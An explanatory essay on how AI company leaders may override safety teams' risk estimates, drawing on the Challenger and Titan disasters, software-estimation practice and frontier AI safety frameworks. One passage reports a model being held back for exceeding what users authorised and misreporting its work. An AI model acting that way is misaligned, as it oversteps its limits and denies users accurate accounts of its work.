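# Limits on chief executives overriding engineers' safety and risk estimates in AI companies

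## What does it mean to override an engineering risk estimate?

Engineers who work on dangerous technology estimate how likely it is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. A leader of the company then decides whether to go ahead. The leader overrides the estimate by setting it aside, openly or indirectly. This differs from risk acceptance, in which the leader goes ahead knowing the estimated risk and answers for the decision. The difference matters a good deal in companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because the chief executive ultimately employs the people who make the estimate and also has a large say in whether the model is released.

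How large a risk is and whether to take it are separate questions, though people often confuse them. The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) is the classic statement of the difference. After bitter disputes over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, Congress had asked whether US agencies should separate the science of toxic chemicals from the regulation of them. The council's committee described risk assessment as using the available facts to define a hazard's effects on people's health, and risk management as weighing the possible responses, along with their economic, social and political consequences, and choosing one. It urged agencies to keep "a clear conceptual distinction" between the two. Regulators must still decide whether to ban a sweetener after a toxicologist estimates how many extra cancers it would cause, and their wish to keep it on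 sale is no reason to lower the estimate.

Standards for risk management still divide the work this way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the usual sequence. An organisation first sets its criteria for acceptable risk. Its analysts then determine the level of risk, as some combination of severity and likelihood. The organisation then compares that level with the criteria and, if the risk is too high, adds safeguards and assesses again. The order matters because a company that sets its limit after seeing the estimate can choose one high enough to accept the risk.

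### Who does what

Engineers build the product, and in an AI company some of them work alongside other researchers as safety evaluators, testing models for dangerous abilities and checking whether the safeguards hold. The chief executive sets budgets and release dates and appoints senior staff, and so can influence an estimate long before anyone writes it down. The board of directors appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them, but depends heavily on what managers report to it. A regulator is a public authority with legal powers over the company. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in American aviation, the regulator sets the maximum acceptable rate of catastrophic accidents. AI companies largely write their own thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk, fixed in advance, at which their rules require a stated response.

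In safety-critical industries, a named person decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how AI companies argue that their models are safe, uses the industry terms "risk owner" and "duty holder" for this person. NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022) require a single accountable individual, rather than a committee, to accept each risk, presumably because committee members can blame one another.

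Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. Under Microsoft's rules, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), staff send an assessment and a recommendation to executive officers, who make the final decision themselves or through delegates. Staff must argue in the recommendation that safeguards have reduced the risk to a low or medium level and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. An officer who rejects the recommendation may doubt the risk estimate or may disagree that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and the rejection alone wouldn't show which.

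### How a company tests a model before release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out safeguards for three stages. During research, staff keep a new model in a sandbox, a computing environment that limits what it can reach. When the company begins to use the model internally, staff test its alignment (whether it behaves as people intend) and monitor it closely. Public release requires further protection against misuse by customers and misaligned behaviour at scale.

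OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the steps that produce a risk estimate. Staff work out how a model could contribute to a severe harm, which for OpenAI includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. They then define tiers of capability for each danger. A model in the middle tier for biological and chemical weapons, for instance, could give meaningful help to a novice who wanted to make a known threat. Evaluators can't reasonably test that directly, so they run proxy tests and compare the scores with levels chosen beforehand. A low score can help rule out that the model has reached the next tier, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. For further evidence, staff ask experts to try to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model, known as red-teaming, and bring in outside evaluators.

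They also ask how well the safeguards work and how much risk would remain with them in place, which is called residual risk. OpenAI treats this analysis and the decision to accept the risk as separate steps. If the residual risk is too high, the company does not deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the company records why and what might make that reasoning stop holding. Such testing sometimes stops a release. In September 2026 OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the model fell short on staying within what users had authorised and on how it reported its work to them.

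Much of this rests on judgement. OpenAI's staff decide whether a model has reached a threshold by what the company calls a holistic judgment of all the evidence. The process doesn't usually end in a percentage. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI companies mostly rely on capability thresholds, and that little research on frontier AI deals explicitly with risk estimates. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts a label such as "moderate" or "critical" as well as a numerical range. There are decent reasons to avoid percentages, since some of the harms have no past cases to count and a single number can suggest a precision that nobody has. The following example still uses percentages because they make it easy to see who changed what.

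### One release, two records

Suppose a company's rules forbid it from releasing any model with more than a 1% chance of causing a severe harm. The safety team estimates a 5% chance for a new model. The chief executive believes the true figure is 0.5% and wants to release it.

The chief executive could ask openly for an exception. The request would state that the team estimates the risk at 5%, that the limit is 1%, and why the chief executive wants to go ahead. The reason might be that the model would do a lot of good, or that a competitor is about to release something worse. Because the rules forbid the release, whoever can waive them, most naturally the board, would have to agree. NASA has a form for this kind of decision, on which the manager signs for the technical case, the assumptions and the reasons for accepting the risk. The technical authorities, engineers who report separately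 from the project's managers, sign their own positions on the same form. Managers also have to revisit the assumptions at set intervals. Such a decision may still be reckless, but the board knows what it has agreed to, and an investigator can find out who accepted what if the harm occurs.

Now suppose the chief executive writes 0.5% in the release document instead of 5%. The model is just as dangerous, but 0.5% is below the 1% limit, so the release needs no exception and appears to the board to comply with the rules. Nobody has formally accepted the 5% risk, because the document doesn't show it.

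It's tempting to think that events will soon show who was right. They probably won't. If the team is right, the chance that the release does no severe harm is 95%; if the chief executive is right, it is 99.5%. Someone who began by giving the two estimates even odds, and then watched the model do no harm, should still give the team's figure odds of about 49%:

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.995) ≈ 0.49

Twenty independent releases, each with a 5% risk of severe harm, carry a 64% chance of at least one such harm, compared with about 10% if the risk is 0.5% per release. A company could still replace its team's estimates for years, see nothing go wrong, and conclude that its leaders have good instincts. Until a severe harm occurs, a board or regulator has little besides the written estimate by which to judge the risk.

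Engineers can be too cautious, and 0.5% may be the better number. Whether an override occurred depends on what the chief executive did with the team's estimate, even if that estimate later turns out to be wrong.

### Four forms of override

The plainest way to override an estimate is to replace it. In the example, the team reports 5% to the chief executive, who reports 0.5% to the board. A leader can get the same result more tactfully by commissioning a second estimate and passing on only the lower one, or by quoting the bottom of the team's range as if it were the middle. In each case, the people who rely on the number wrongly believe that it came from the engineers' analysis.

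A chief executive can override a risk estimate without changing it by moving the threshold it is compared against. For example, the chief executive might keep the team's 5% estimate in the file but have the company raise its limit from 1% to 6% the week before release. This is arguably a kind of risk acceptance, since nobody has disputed the 5%. NASA takes that view. It holds that managers who relax a safety requirement or grant a waiver are accepting risk, whatever they call it, and need the same reasons and signatures as for any other acceptance. Companies sometimes have good grounds for changing a limit, particularly one they set when they knew less. The change becomes an override when leaders make it to avoid the consequences of a particular estimate and present the result as ordinary compliance.

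With capability thresholds, a leader may not have to change a number to override a risk estimate. If a limit depends on a word like "meaningful" or "substantial", someone can move it by reading the word more generously. A company can also move a limit by quietly dropping its safety margin, which allows for error in the tests or the safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues report that AI developers often fail to include such margins.

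Reversing the burden of proof changes what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, which in this field is most of the time. Suppose the team's 5% estimate sits inside a range from 0.8% to 12%, and the original rule permits release only if the risk is proven to be below 1%. The evidence doesn't prove that, so the model can't ship. If the chief executive then announces that the model will ship unless the team can prove the risk is above 1%, the same evidence permits the release, even though no one has changed the estimate. Engineers complained of this kind of reversal after the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. OpenAI says it has done the opposite, treating models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. This practice will sometimes hold back a harmless model or add safeguards it doesn't need. A leader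 may reasonably argue for a different default, but should do so before the team reports.

Shaping the inputs is the hardest form of override to see. The chief executive cuts testing from six weeks to one, moves two evaluators to a product team and appoints a head of safety who has always thought the team too pessimistic, and the estimate comes back at 0.9%. Nobody has altered a figure, and the board receives the safety team's own number. The pressure need not be deliberate. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, report that release deadlines took priority over two employees' warnings about the monitoring of models during tests. OpenAI says that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report.

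Appointments matter because an estimate contains choices that the data do not settle. The National Research Council gave the example of a chemical tested only at high doses. Someone has to choose the mathematical model that predicts its effects at low doses, and that choice can involve policy as well as science. The Council's committee wanted agencies to settle such choices in written guidelines beforehand, and to explain in each assessment which ones they had made. An AI evaluator faces similar choices about how hard to push a model in testing, or how far to trust a stand-in test. A leader who picks the evaluators has some influence over all these choices. Outside assessors help less if the company picks them too. Ziosi and colleagues note that in many "external" audits, the developer selects and pays the assessor, defines the scope, and may be able to block publication of a bad result.

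NASA treats the cancellation of a promised test as a proposal to accept risk. It also recognises that people can accept a risk without meaning to, for instance by deciding not to look into it beyond a rough first judgement. Rules like these can catch the cancellation of a planned test, but they are much less useful when the schedule never had room for the test.

Deadlines, hiring and budgets are also ordinary parts of a chief executive's job, so not every tight schedule should count as an override. It makes more sense to use the term when a leader used those powers to get a lower risk estimate, or kept treating the estimate as sound after learning that their decisions had weakened it.

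An executive who gives the team new evidence is not overriding its estimate. The National Research Council thought that risk assessors and risk managers should keep talking to each other, and it advised against moving assessment into a separate organisation. Suppose the team estimates a risk of 5%, and the chief executive notices that it tested a version of the model without the final safeguards. The team repeats the tests on the right version, finds that the risk is 0.7%, and signs the new figure. The release now complies with the rules, and the estimate is still the team's own. It is harder to say how much evidence a revision of that size should require, but the evidence has to go to the team, and the team has to be free to find it unconvincing. If it does, the estimate stays at 5%, and the chief executive can hold the model back or ask the board for an exception.

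## What happened when leaders set aside their engineers' warnings?

The official records of two disasters, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and of the Titan submersible in 2023, are detailed enough to trace how leaders set aside warnings from their staff. The day before Challenger's last launch, a contractor's executives withdrew their engineers' advice not to fly, and the officials in charge of the launch never heard that advice. The chief executive of OceanGate, which ran the Titan, heard his staff's warnings in person and fired two of the people who gave them.

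### Challenger: the night before the launch

The shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments, and each joint had a pair of rubber O-rings to keep hot gas from leaking out. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* recounts that Challenger exploded 73 seconds into the shuttle program's 25th flight, with seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to destroyed seals in one joint of the right-hand booster.

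Morton Thiokol built the space shuttle's boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the contract. On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at the Florida launch site the next morning. They raised concerns about the cold with Marshall in an early-evening call. Judson Lovingood of Marshall thought they were recommending a delay, and suggested alerting the programme's senior managers. Stanley Reinartz, who ran Marshall's shuttle office, heard only questions that needed study. He told the Presidential Commission that he himself had decided not to take the matter higher.

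The main teleconference began at 8:45 p.m. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, explained that just after ignition, the first O-ring has to move into place and seal the joint while pressure pushes the metal parts apart. Cold rubber is stiffer and moves more slowly, and he compared using it to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. If the first ring failed within roughly the first sixth of a second, the second would probably hold. After that, the engineers had much less confidence in the second ring, and Boisjoly feared that the cold would delay the first ring's sealing past that point.

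Boisjoly's best evidence was a launch in January 1985, the coldest flight yet, when the rings were at about 53°F. Hot gas had got past a first ring and blackened the grease around almost a third of the joint. Someone on the call pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F, but Boisjoly answered that the damage on the colder flight was much worse. When the others asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, and that he had been trying since October to get better data on how the rubber behaved. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then presented the company's recommendation not to launch with the rings below 53°F.

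Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, disagreed. NASA's case for flying already assumed that a joint might depend on a single ring, and he thought the new data did not weaken that case. A full-size ring had sealed in two tests at 30°F, though in a test rig rather than a real joint. No launch rule mentioned the temperature of the joints, and he thought Thiokol was inventing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. He thought the new rule might keep the shuttle on the ground until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

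At that point Thiokol could have stopped the launch by repeating its recommendation against it. Joe Kilminster, who ran its booster programme, had backed his engineers, but he now asked for five minutes to talk privately. Thiokol muted the line for about half an hour.

Jerald Mason, the senior executive in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint again for the executives, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Each stopped when he saw that he wasn't persuading them. Mason told Lund to take off his "engineering hat" and put on his "management hat". Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth executive then made the decision among themselves. They reasoned that the first ring could lose three times as much rubber as on the worst flight so far and still seal, and that the second ring was in position if the first failed to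 seal. Boisjoly testified that no engineer ever spoke in favour of launching and that nobody polled the engineers.

Meanwhile Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior man on site, was arguing with the NASA managers at the launch site. He understood that Thiokol had qualified the motor only down to 40°F. Even if 53°F was too strict, he couldn't see how NASA could accept a launch far below 40°F. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this was absurd, because that much propellant would barely cool in a few hours, however cold the air was.

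At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and read out a recommendation to launch. He said Thiokol was still concerned about the cold, but the data were inconclusive. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Soon afterwards he and Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme's manager, to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters. They didn't mention the O-rings. Mulloy regarded the problem as one for his own level of management, and thought he and Thiokol had resolved it. Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore and the launch director, Gene Thomas, all testified that they hadn't known about Thiokol's objections. Thomas said that if they had known, they would not have launched below 53°F.

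### How the burden of proof moved

Before a shuttle flight, contractors normally had to show that their hardware was ready. Lund told the Commission that the roles switched that night and "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He said he didn't notice the change until days later, but Boisjoly noticed it at the time from the tone of the comments on the call.

The evidence did not change during the private discussion. It was too limited to show either that the seal would hold at 26°F or that it would fail, so requiring proof of failure instead of proof of safety was enough to reverse the answer. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out at the hearing that any proof that all the seals would fail would have been wrong, because five held on Challenger's last flight.

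The next morning, NASA received a similar warning about ice on the launch pad. Rockwell, which built the shuttle orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure a safe launch because nobody knew where the ice would fly when the engines lit. NASA's own engineers judged the danger small, and the countdown went on. The ice did not cause the accident. The Commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous and did not conclude that NASA had overridden a recommendation against launching, but it criticised NASA for appearing to require a contractor to prove that the launch was unsafe.

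Boisjoly testified that managers have every right to take an engineer's advice and then decide for themselves. But Thiokol's executives recommended the launch in the company's name, without telling NASA that they were accepting the risk over their engineers' opposition. Lund, whose job was to speak for the engineers, joined the managers in making the recommendation. The Commission concluded that the executives had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, and against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

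### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The engineers gave no probability in their warning that night. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Richard Feynman's appendix to the Commission's report, gives the estimates he got when he asked people around the programme how likely NASA was to lose a shuttle and its crew. They ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight, from working engineers, to about 1 in 100,000, from managers. Feynman noted that, by the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

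For a programme of 100 flights, assuming the same independent risk on each, the two estimates imply the following:

| Risk per flight | Expected losses in 100 flights | Chance of at least one loss in 100 flights | Chance of 24 flights without a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 63% | 79% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 99.98% |

Managers could keep their estimate because, as the last column shows, the shuttle's 24 safe flights before the accident were likely under either figure. A first loss on the 25th flight was nearly 800 times more probable under the engineers' estimate. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, for a total of two losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

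Better evidence was available before the Challenger accident. A range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer rate for mature designs, and that great care might bring it just below 1 in 100. The shuttle had two boosters, so its risk of a booster failure would be double the rate for a single rocket. NASA officials objected that the rockets in the study were uncrewed, and that on a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

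Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger accident, could not tell whether NASA's managers believed their own estimate that the chance of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100,000 per flight. He suggested that they may have wanted to reassure the government, which paid for the shuttle, or that they may have been sincere and out of touch with their own engineers.

The engineers also disagreed with one another about how likely the shuttle's main engines were to fail. Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, put the chance at 1 in 10,000, Marshall's engineers said 1 in 300, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. Management again said 1 in 100,000. A leader who wants a low estimate may therefore be able to find an engineer, often one who works for the supplier, who sincerely believes it.

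### Titan: a chief executive who heard the warnings

Stockton Rush co-founded and ran OceanGate and piloted its submersibles. He planned to take paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down, in a vessel with a carbon-fibre hull. On 18 June 2023 the hull imploded, killing Rush and the four people with him. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) called the deaths preventable.

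The best-known warning came more than five years earlier and concerned a previous hull. David Lochridge, OceanGate's former director of marine operations according to The Jerusalem Post, was responsible for the safety of crew and clients. In January 2018 he submitted a *Quality Inspection Report* listing 26 items that needed correction or further attention, and wrote that nobody should use the submersible in trials until the company had dealt with them. The report records, for example, an O-ring groove that departed from standard design, and calls for non-destructive testing of a glued joint, one face of which he could no longer inspect.

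Rush met Lochridge the next day, with the director of engineering and other senior staff, for two hours. Lochridge argued for more testing of the hull before anyone dived in it. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, the company never formally answered the report or acted on it. The company fired him four days after the meeting, stating in its letter that he and Rush had reached an impasse over the hull.

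In December 2018 Rush took the submersible down alone to 3,939 metres, and OceanGate announced that the dive had completely validated its engineering. The following April, another submersible pilot who joined a deep dive heard sounds like gunshots from one part of the hull. He wrote to Rush that they suggested a worsening local flaw. OceanGate's director of engineering, who thought the hull was flexing too much, then refused to approve that summer's Titanic expedition, which forced Rush to schedule more test dives. In May, one of the company's pilots inspected the hull before a dive and found a crack about four feet long on the inside.

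Former senior staff told investigators that Rush wanted to grind the crack out and dive again within three weeks. OceanGate truthfully told its customers that it had lost its support ship, but did not mention the crack. In July it fired the director of engineering. Pressure tests that autumn led the company to limit the hull to 3,000 metres, too shallow to reach the Titanic.

The second hull was also carbon fibre, because Rush would consider nothing else. In July 2022, people aboard heard a loud bang as the submersible neared the surface after its 80th dive, counting those made with the first hull. A director told a contractor who raised this and other concerns that she had a bad attitude, and OceanGate sent her home before her contract ended. Sensors in the hull had recorded the event, and the Coast Guard concluded that their data already showed a significant structural failure. An engineer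 who had worked on the monitoring system testified that it should be used between dives, to decide whether to inspect or retire the hull. Rush instead relied on it to warn him during a dive. The Jerusalem Post reports that he had set all its alert thresholds himself and opposed fitting an audible alarm.

Passengers could not easily judge the risk themselves. Their liability waiver called the vessel experimental and mentioned death nine times, but it also referred to "fewer than 90 dives", although the hull they were about to enter had made only 35.

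### The checks around Rush

OceanGate's rules gave each expedition's mission director the power to cancel a dive, but Rush, the chief executive and main pilot, overruled mission directors. Several employees also regarded him as the safety officer. The company's safety manual called for a director of safety, but investigators could not find anyone who held the job. The manual also had a points system under which three serious safety issues should cancel a dive, but investigators found no dive that had been cancelled under it.

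The board had six members and met regularly, but Rush controlled most of the information it received. One member was a retired Coast Guard admiral whom the company had advertised as a source of regulatory expertise. He told investigators that he had no such expertise and that he had repeatedly told Rush so. He also said that the board worked by consensus and that he could not recall any member expressing disagreement at a meeting.

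An independent body called a classification society usually checks a submersible's design and construction against published standards. No such body had ever classed Titan. In 2018, more than 20 submersible specialists signed a letter urging Rush to follow industry practice. The professional society that organized their conference decided that its rules did not allow it to send the letter formally, but Rush received a copy and telephoned to complain.

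Regulators also had a chance to intervene. Two weeks after his dismissal, Lochridge filed a whistleblower complaint with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace-safety agency. OceanGate sued him. The agency had a backlog and never began investigating, and its investigator's email about the case did not reach the intended Coast Guard official. Lochridge withdrew the complaint that December, worn down by the legal fight. The Coast Guard thinks early intervention might have led OceanGate to comply with the rules or drop its Titanic plans. It also found that OceanGate had kept regulators away by intimidation, by exploiting allowances for scientific work, and by calling its passengers "mission specialists". The NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), the parallel report by the US transport accident investigator, lists insufficient regulation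 among the safety issues, along with OceanGate's inadequate engineering process and its flawed analysis of the sensor data.

Better communication might have saved Challenger, since the launch director said he would have stopped the launch if he had known of the engineers' warnings. It would have done little for Titan, because Rush had already received the inspection report, the pilot's email and his engineering director's refusal. Rush dived in the hull himself, so even the risk to his own life did not make him cautious. This suggests that he sincerely thought his critics were wrong, which can make a leader harder to stop than if he were cynical.

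### Vaughan's objection

The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputes the common account of the Challenger disaster, in which managers under pressure knowingly broke the rules and overruled their engineers. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) traces the O-ring decisions back to the shuttle's early flights, using NASA and Thiokol documents and interviews with the people involved.

Vaughan found the same sequence repeatedly. Engineers discovered damage that the design did not allow for. They analysed it, concluded that the joint would still work, and recommended flying, and their managers agreed. The shuttle came back safely, and at the next review they treated that amount of damage as normal. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. On her account, the managers were following NASA's rules, including the formal procedure for waiving a launch constraint. When they challenged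 Thiokol on the night before the Challenger launch, they were asking for the kind of quantitative evidence that engineers on both sides usually demanded of each other.

Much of the testimony to the Presidential Commission fits her account. Boisjoly's main chart that night was unchanged from an earlier presentation, where it had listed the reasons for continuing to fly. He told the Commission that part of it had been his own "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal conditions. Aldrich discovered afterwards that the booster project had not classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so he had received no anomaly reports about it. Thiokol and Marshall both certified the boosters for this flight in January without mentioning the O-rings.

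Standards had moved so far that even the engineers advised only against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the flight on which gas had done the worst damage to the seals. Their recommendation would have allowed another launch at that same temperature.

Feynman described the same drift, though he criticized managers much more harshly. The executives' "safety factor of three" meant that erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which the ring would fail. He compared this to a bridge in which a beam has cracked a third of the way through. The designers never meant the beam to crack, so the crack shows that the design has failed, and the remaining two-thirds is not a safety margin.

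Richard Feynman found that NASA had loosened the rules for turbine blades in the space shuttle's main engines step by step, each time with an argument that sounded reasonable. NASA seems to have started by requiring two sample engines to each run without failure for twice the operating time it wanted to certify. It later set a limit of 1,375 seconds for one set of blades, the point at which inspectors had first seen cracks. Then it stopped counting cracks as failures and counted only broken blades, and by that definition no engine had failed.

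Critics who hold the managers responsible can point out that by the night before the launch, the engineers no longer regarded the risk as normal. They recommended against launching, and executives reversed that recommendation after a discussion in which the engineers' objections had no effect. The engineers were asked for numbers to support a delay, though by custom the people who wanted to fly had to supply them. Critics can also cite the waivers. Mulloy had waived the constraint on the O-rings for six flights in a row, and neither Aldrich nor Moore knew that the constraint existed. The Commission thought Marshall's managers tended to contain serious problems instead of reporting them. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission concluded that managers there and at Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

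These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because each is strongest on a different period. Vaughan explains why everyone kept flying with damaged seals for years. Her account is less convincing about the half-hour in which Thiokol changed its answer, when people with the same history looked at the same charts and split largely by job. Her account also only partly fits Titan. Rush treated each dive he survived as proof that the hull was sound, but many of the people around him never agreed, and OceanGate got rid of some of them.

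If Thiokol's engineers had held a binding veto on 27 January, they would have used it, and Challenger would not have launched the next morning. But they would probably not have used a veto at the formal readiness review twelve days earlier, and the shuttle would have kept flying with the same joints on warmer days. A veto over the final decision stops leaders from overriding the engineers' estimate, but it doesn't correct an estimate that has drifted from the actual risk.

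Catching the drift has to start earlier, with someone comparing each surprise to what the designers originally expected, and with waivers reaching people who didn't grant them. The Commission faulted NASA for having no system that made every level of management consider waivers. Feynman did find that standards had held in one part of the shuttle programme, the flight software. A separate group tested each new version as a suspicious customer would, and treated any error it found as very serious. Managers had recently suggested cutting back those tests because they seemed unnecessary after so many successful flights.

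## Who should own the estimate, and who the decision?

A company that separates its risk estimates from its decisions still needs a rule for who has the final say on each. The usual proposal is that the people with the technical knowledge own the estimate and an accountable leader owns the decision. Owning the estimate means being the only people who may change it, though anyone may question it.

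### A rule from software planning

Programmers have worked under such a rule for decades, with much less at stake. In Extreme Programming, a method of developing software in short cycles, programmers estimate how long each feature will take. The "customers", meaning whoever speaks for the business, choose which features to build but don't set the estimates. *Embracing Change with Extreme Programming* (Beck, 1999) compares planning a release to shopping for groceries, with the estimates as prices and the team's measured speed as the budget.

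Managers can still question an estimate. Shore and Warden (2010), in *The Art of Agile Development*, imagine a product manager who wants a toaster to pop up when the toast is done. The programmers give a high estimate, and when the manager asks why, they explain that they plan to detect the brownness of the bread with an optical sensor and custom software. Other toasters use a timer, and the manager says that will do. The programmers then lower their estimate because the manager has changed what they are estimating. Industrial XP's *The Planning Game* encourages this kind of questioning, since estimates are often wrong, but leaves the final figure to the people who will do the work.

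Wells (1999), in *Release Planning*, tells managers who dislike a plan not to change the estimates behind it: "You must not do this." A lower estimate doesn't shorten the work and only postpones the trouble. Wells tells managers to negotiate a different plan instead. They can set any three of the project's scope, staffing, schedule and quality, but the developers set the fourth. Beck's *Extreme Planning* gives an example from a payroll system for Chrysler. Senior managers who asked what the developers could do to finish sooner were told "nothing"; the users had already set aside low-priority features to fit the time available.

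The rule also restrains developers. Customers may choose to ship software with a known defect if a delay would cost more. A programmer who doubles an estimate to block a feature they dislike takes that kind of choice away from the customers. A safety evaluator who believes a risk is 1% but reports 5% because the release seems unwise does the same. O'Reilly's *Splitting Business and Technical Responsibility*, a chapter of *Extreme Programming Explained*, warns that a project suffers if either the business or the technical side gains too much power.

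The software practice carries over easily in one respect: a chief executive of an AI company who dislikes a 5% risk estimate could offer the model to fewer customers, remove a dangerous ability or add safeguards, and then ask the team to estimate again. But programmers find out within weeks whether their estimates were accurate. Shore and Warden point out that programmers who pad their estimates finish early and take on more work in the next cycle. A safety team that puts a 0.5% risk at 5% may never learn that its estimate was too high.

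The software rule also assumes that the person who decides will live with the result. Beck traces the split to the architect Christopher Alexander, who thought that the people who occupy a building should make the most important decisions about it, with a professional's help. A chief executive bears only a small part of the harm a dangerous model might do. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who judged AI's users and the wider public the most vulnerable to its risks and assigned most of the responsibility to developers and governments. The analogy therefore supports a chief executive's authority over the decision less than it first seems to.

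### The case for the chief executive's last word

If a release goes badly, the board, the courts and the public will hold the chief executive responsible. It seems unfair to do that while forbidding chief executives to use their own judgement about the risk estimate, which is the most important input to the decision. A chief executive might also argue that a company in which nobody can overrule a department isn't really under anyone's control.

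This is a good argument for giving one person the decision, and NASA's rules do so for the same reason. It is a much weaker argument for letting that person change the estimate. A chief executive who thinks the team is wrong can openly ask for an exception, and changing the team's figure doesn't make the chief executive any more responsible for the decision.

A chief executive also sees things that engineers don't, such as that the model might speed up medical research or that a less careful rival might be about to release something similar. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,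 has argued that stopping AI development would be a mistake because AI has benefits and because authoritarian states must not build it first.

Most of this affects whether to take a risk, not how large the risk is. Rivals' conduct is a partial exception, because releasing a model that helps novices with a weapon adds less danger if a competitor's model already gives them the same help. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, think that where AI worsens an existing danger, a limit should usually apply to the added risk. An executive who knows what a competitor is about to release therefore has evidence that the team needs. But Koessler and colleagues also warn that if each company counts the releases it expects from others, each can behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

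The remaining argument is that specialists make mistakes which a good generalist can correct. There is decent evidence for this. In 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit, ran a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, some with the help of AI models and some with only the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, had asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three main tasks:

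| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, usually about matters outside their own profession. They did better than the virologists, but the sample included only 17 virologists, so the gap is uncertain. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

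Specialists have erred in the other direction too. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. Engineers may also be biased in favor of what they have built, which may explain why Rocketdyne's engineers put the chance of a shuttle engine failing far below Marshall's figure.

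So an outsider's correction can help, but it matters who the outsider is. The people who beat the virologists had a record of accurate forecasts, and running a successful company doesn't give a chief executive one. A chief executive who finds the team too relaxed can also take more precautions without changing the estimate, so only one who wants to be less careful has a reason to change it. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that, at the end of November 2026, Amodei postponed the training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment.

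### The case against

The chief executive gains from a low risk estimate because it lets the company release the model on time, and the people the model might harm are mostly outside the company. Saeri and colleagues describe this as moral hazard: a developer that slows down for safety bears the burden itself, while most of the benefit goes to everyone else. Setting a risk limit in advance only partly helps. Koessler and colleagues argue that it stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but strengthens its incentive to find a low risk. Because the estimates are uncertain and partly subjective, a company can produce the low estimate it wants through what looks like proper analysis.

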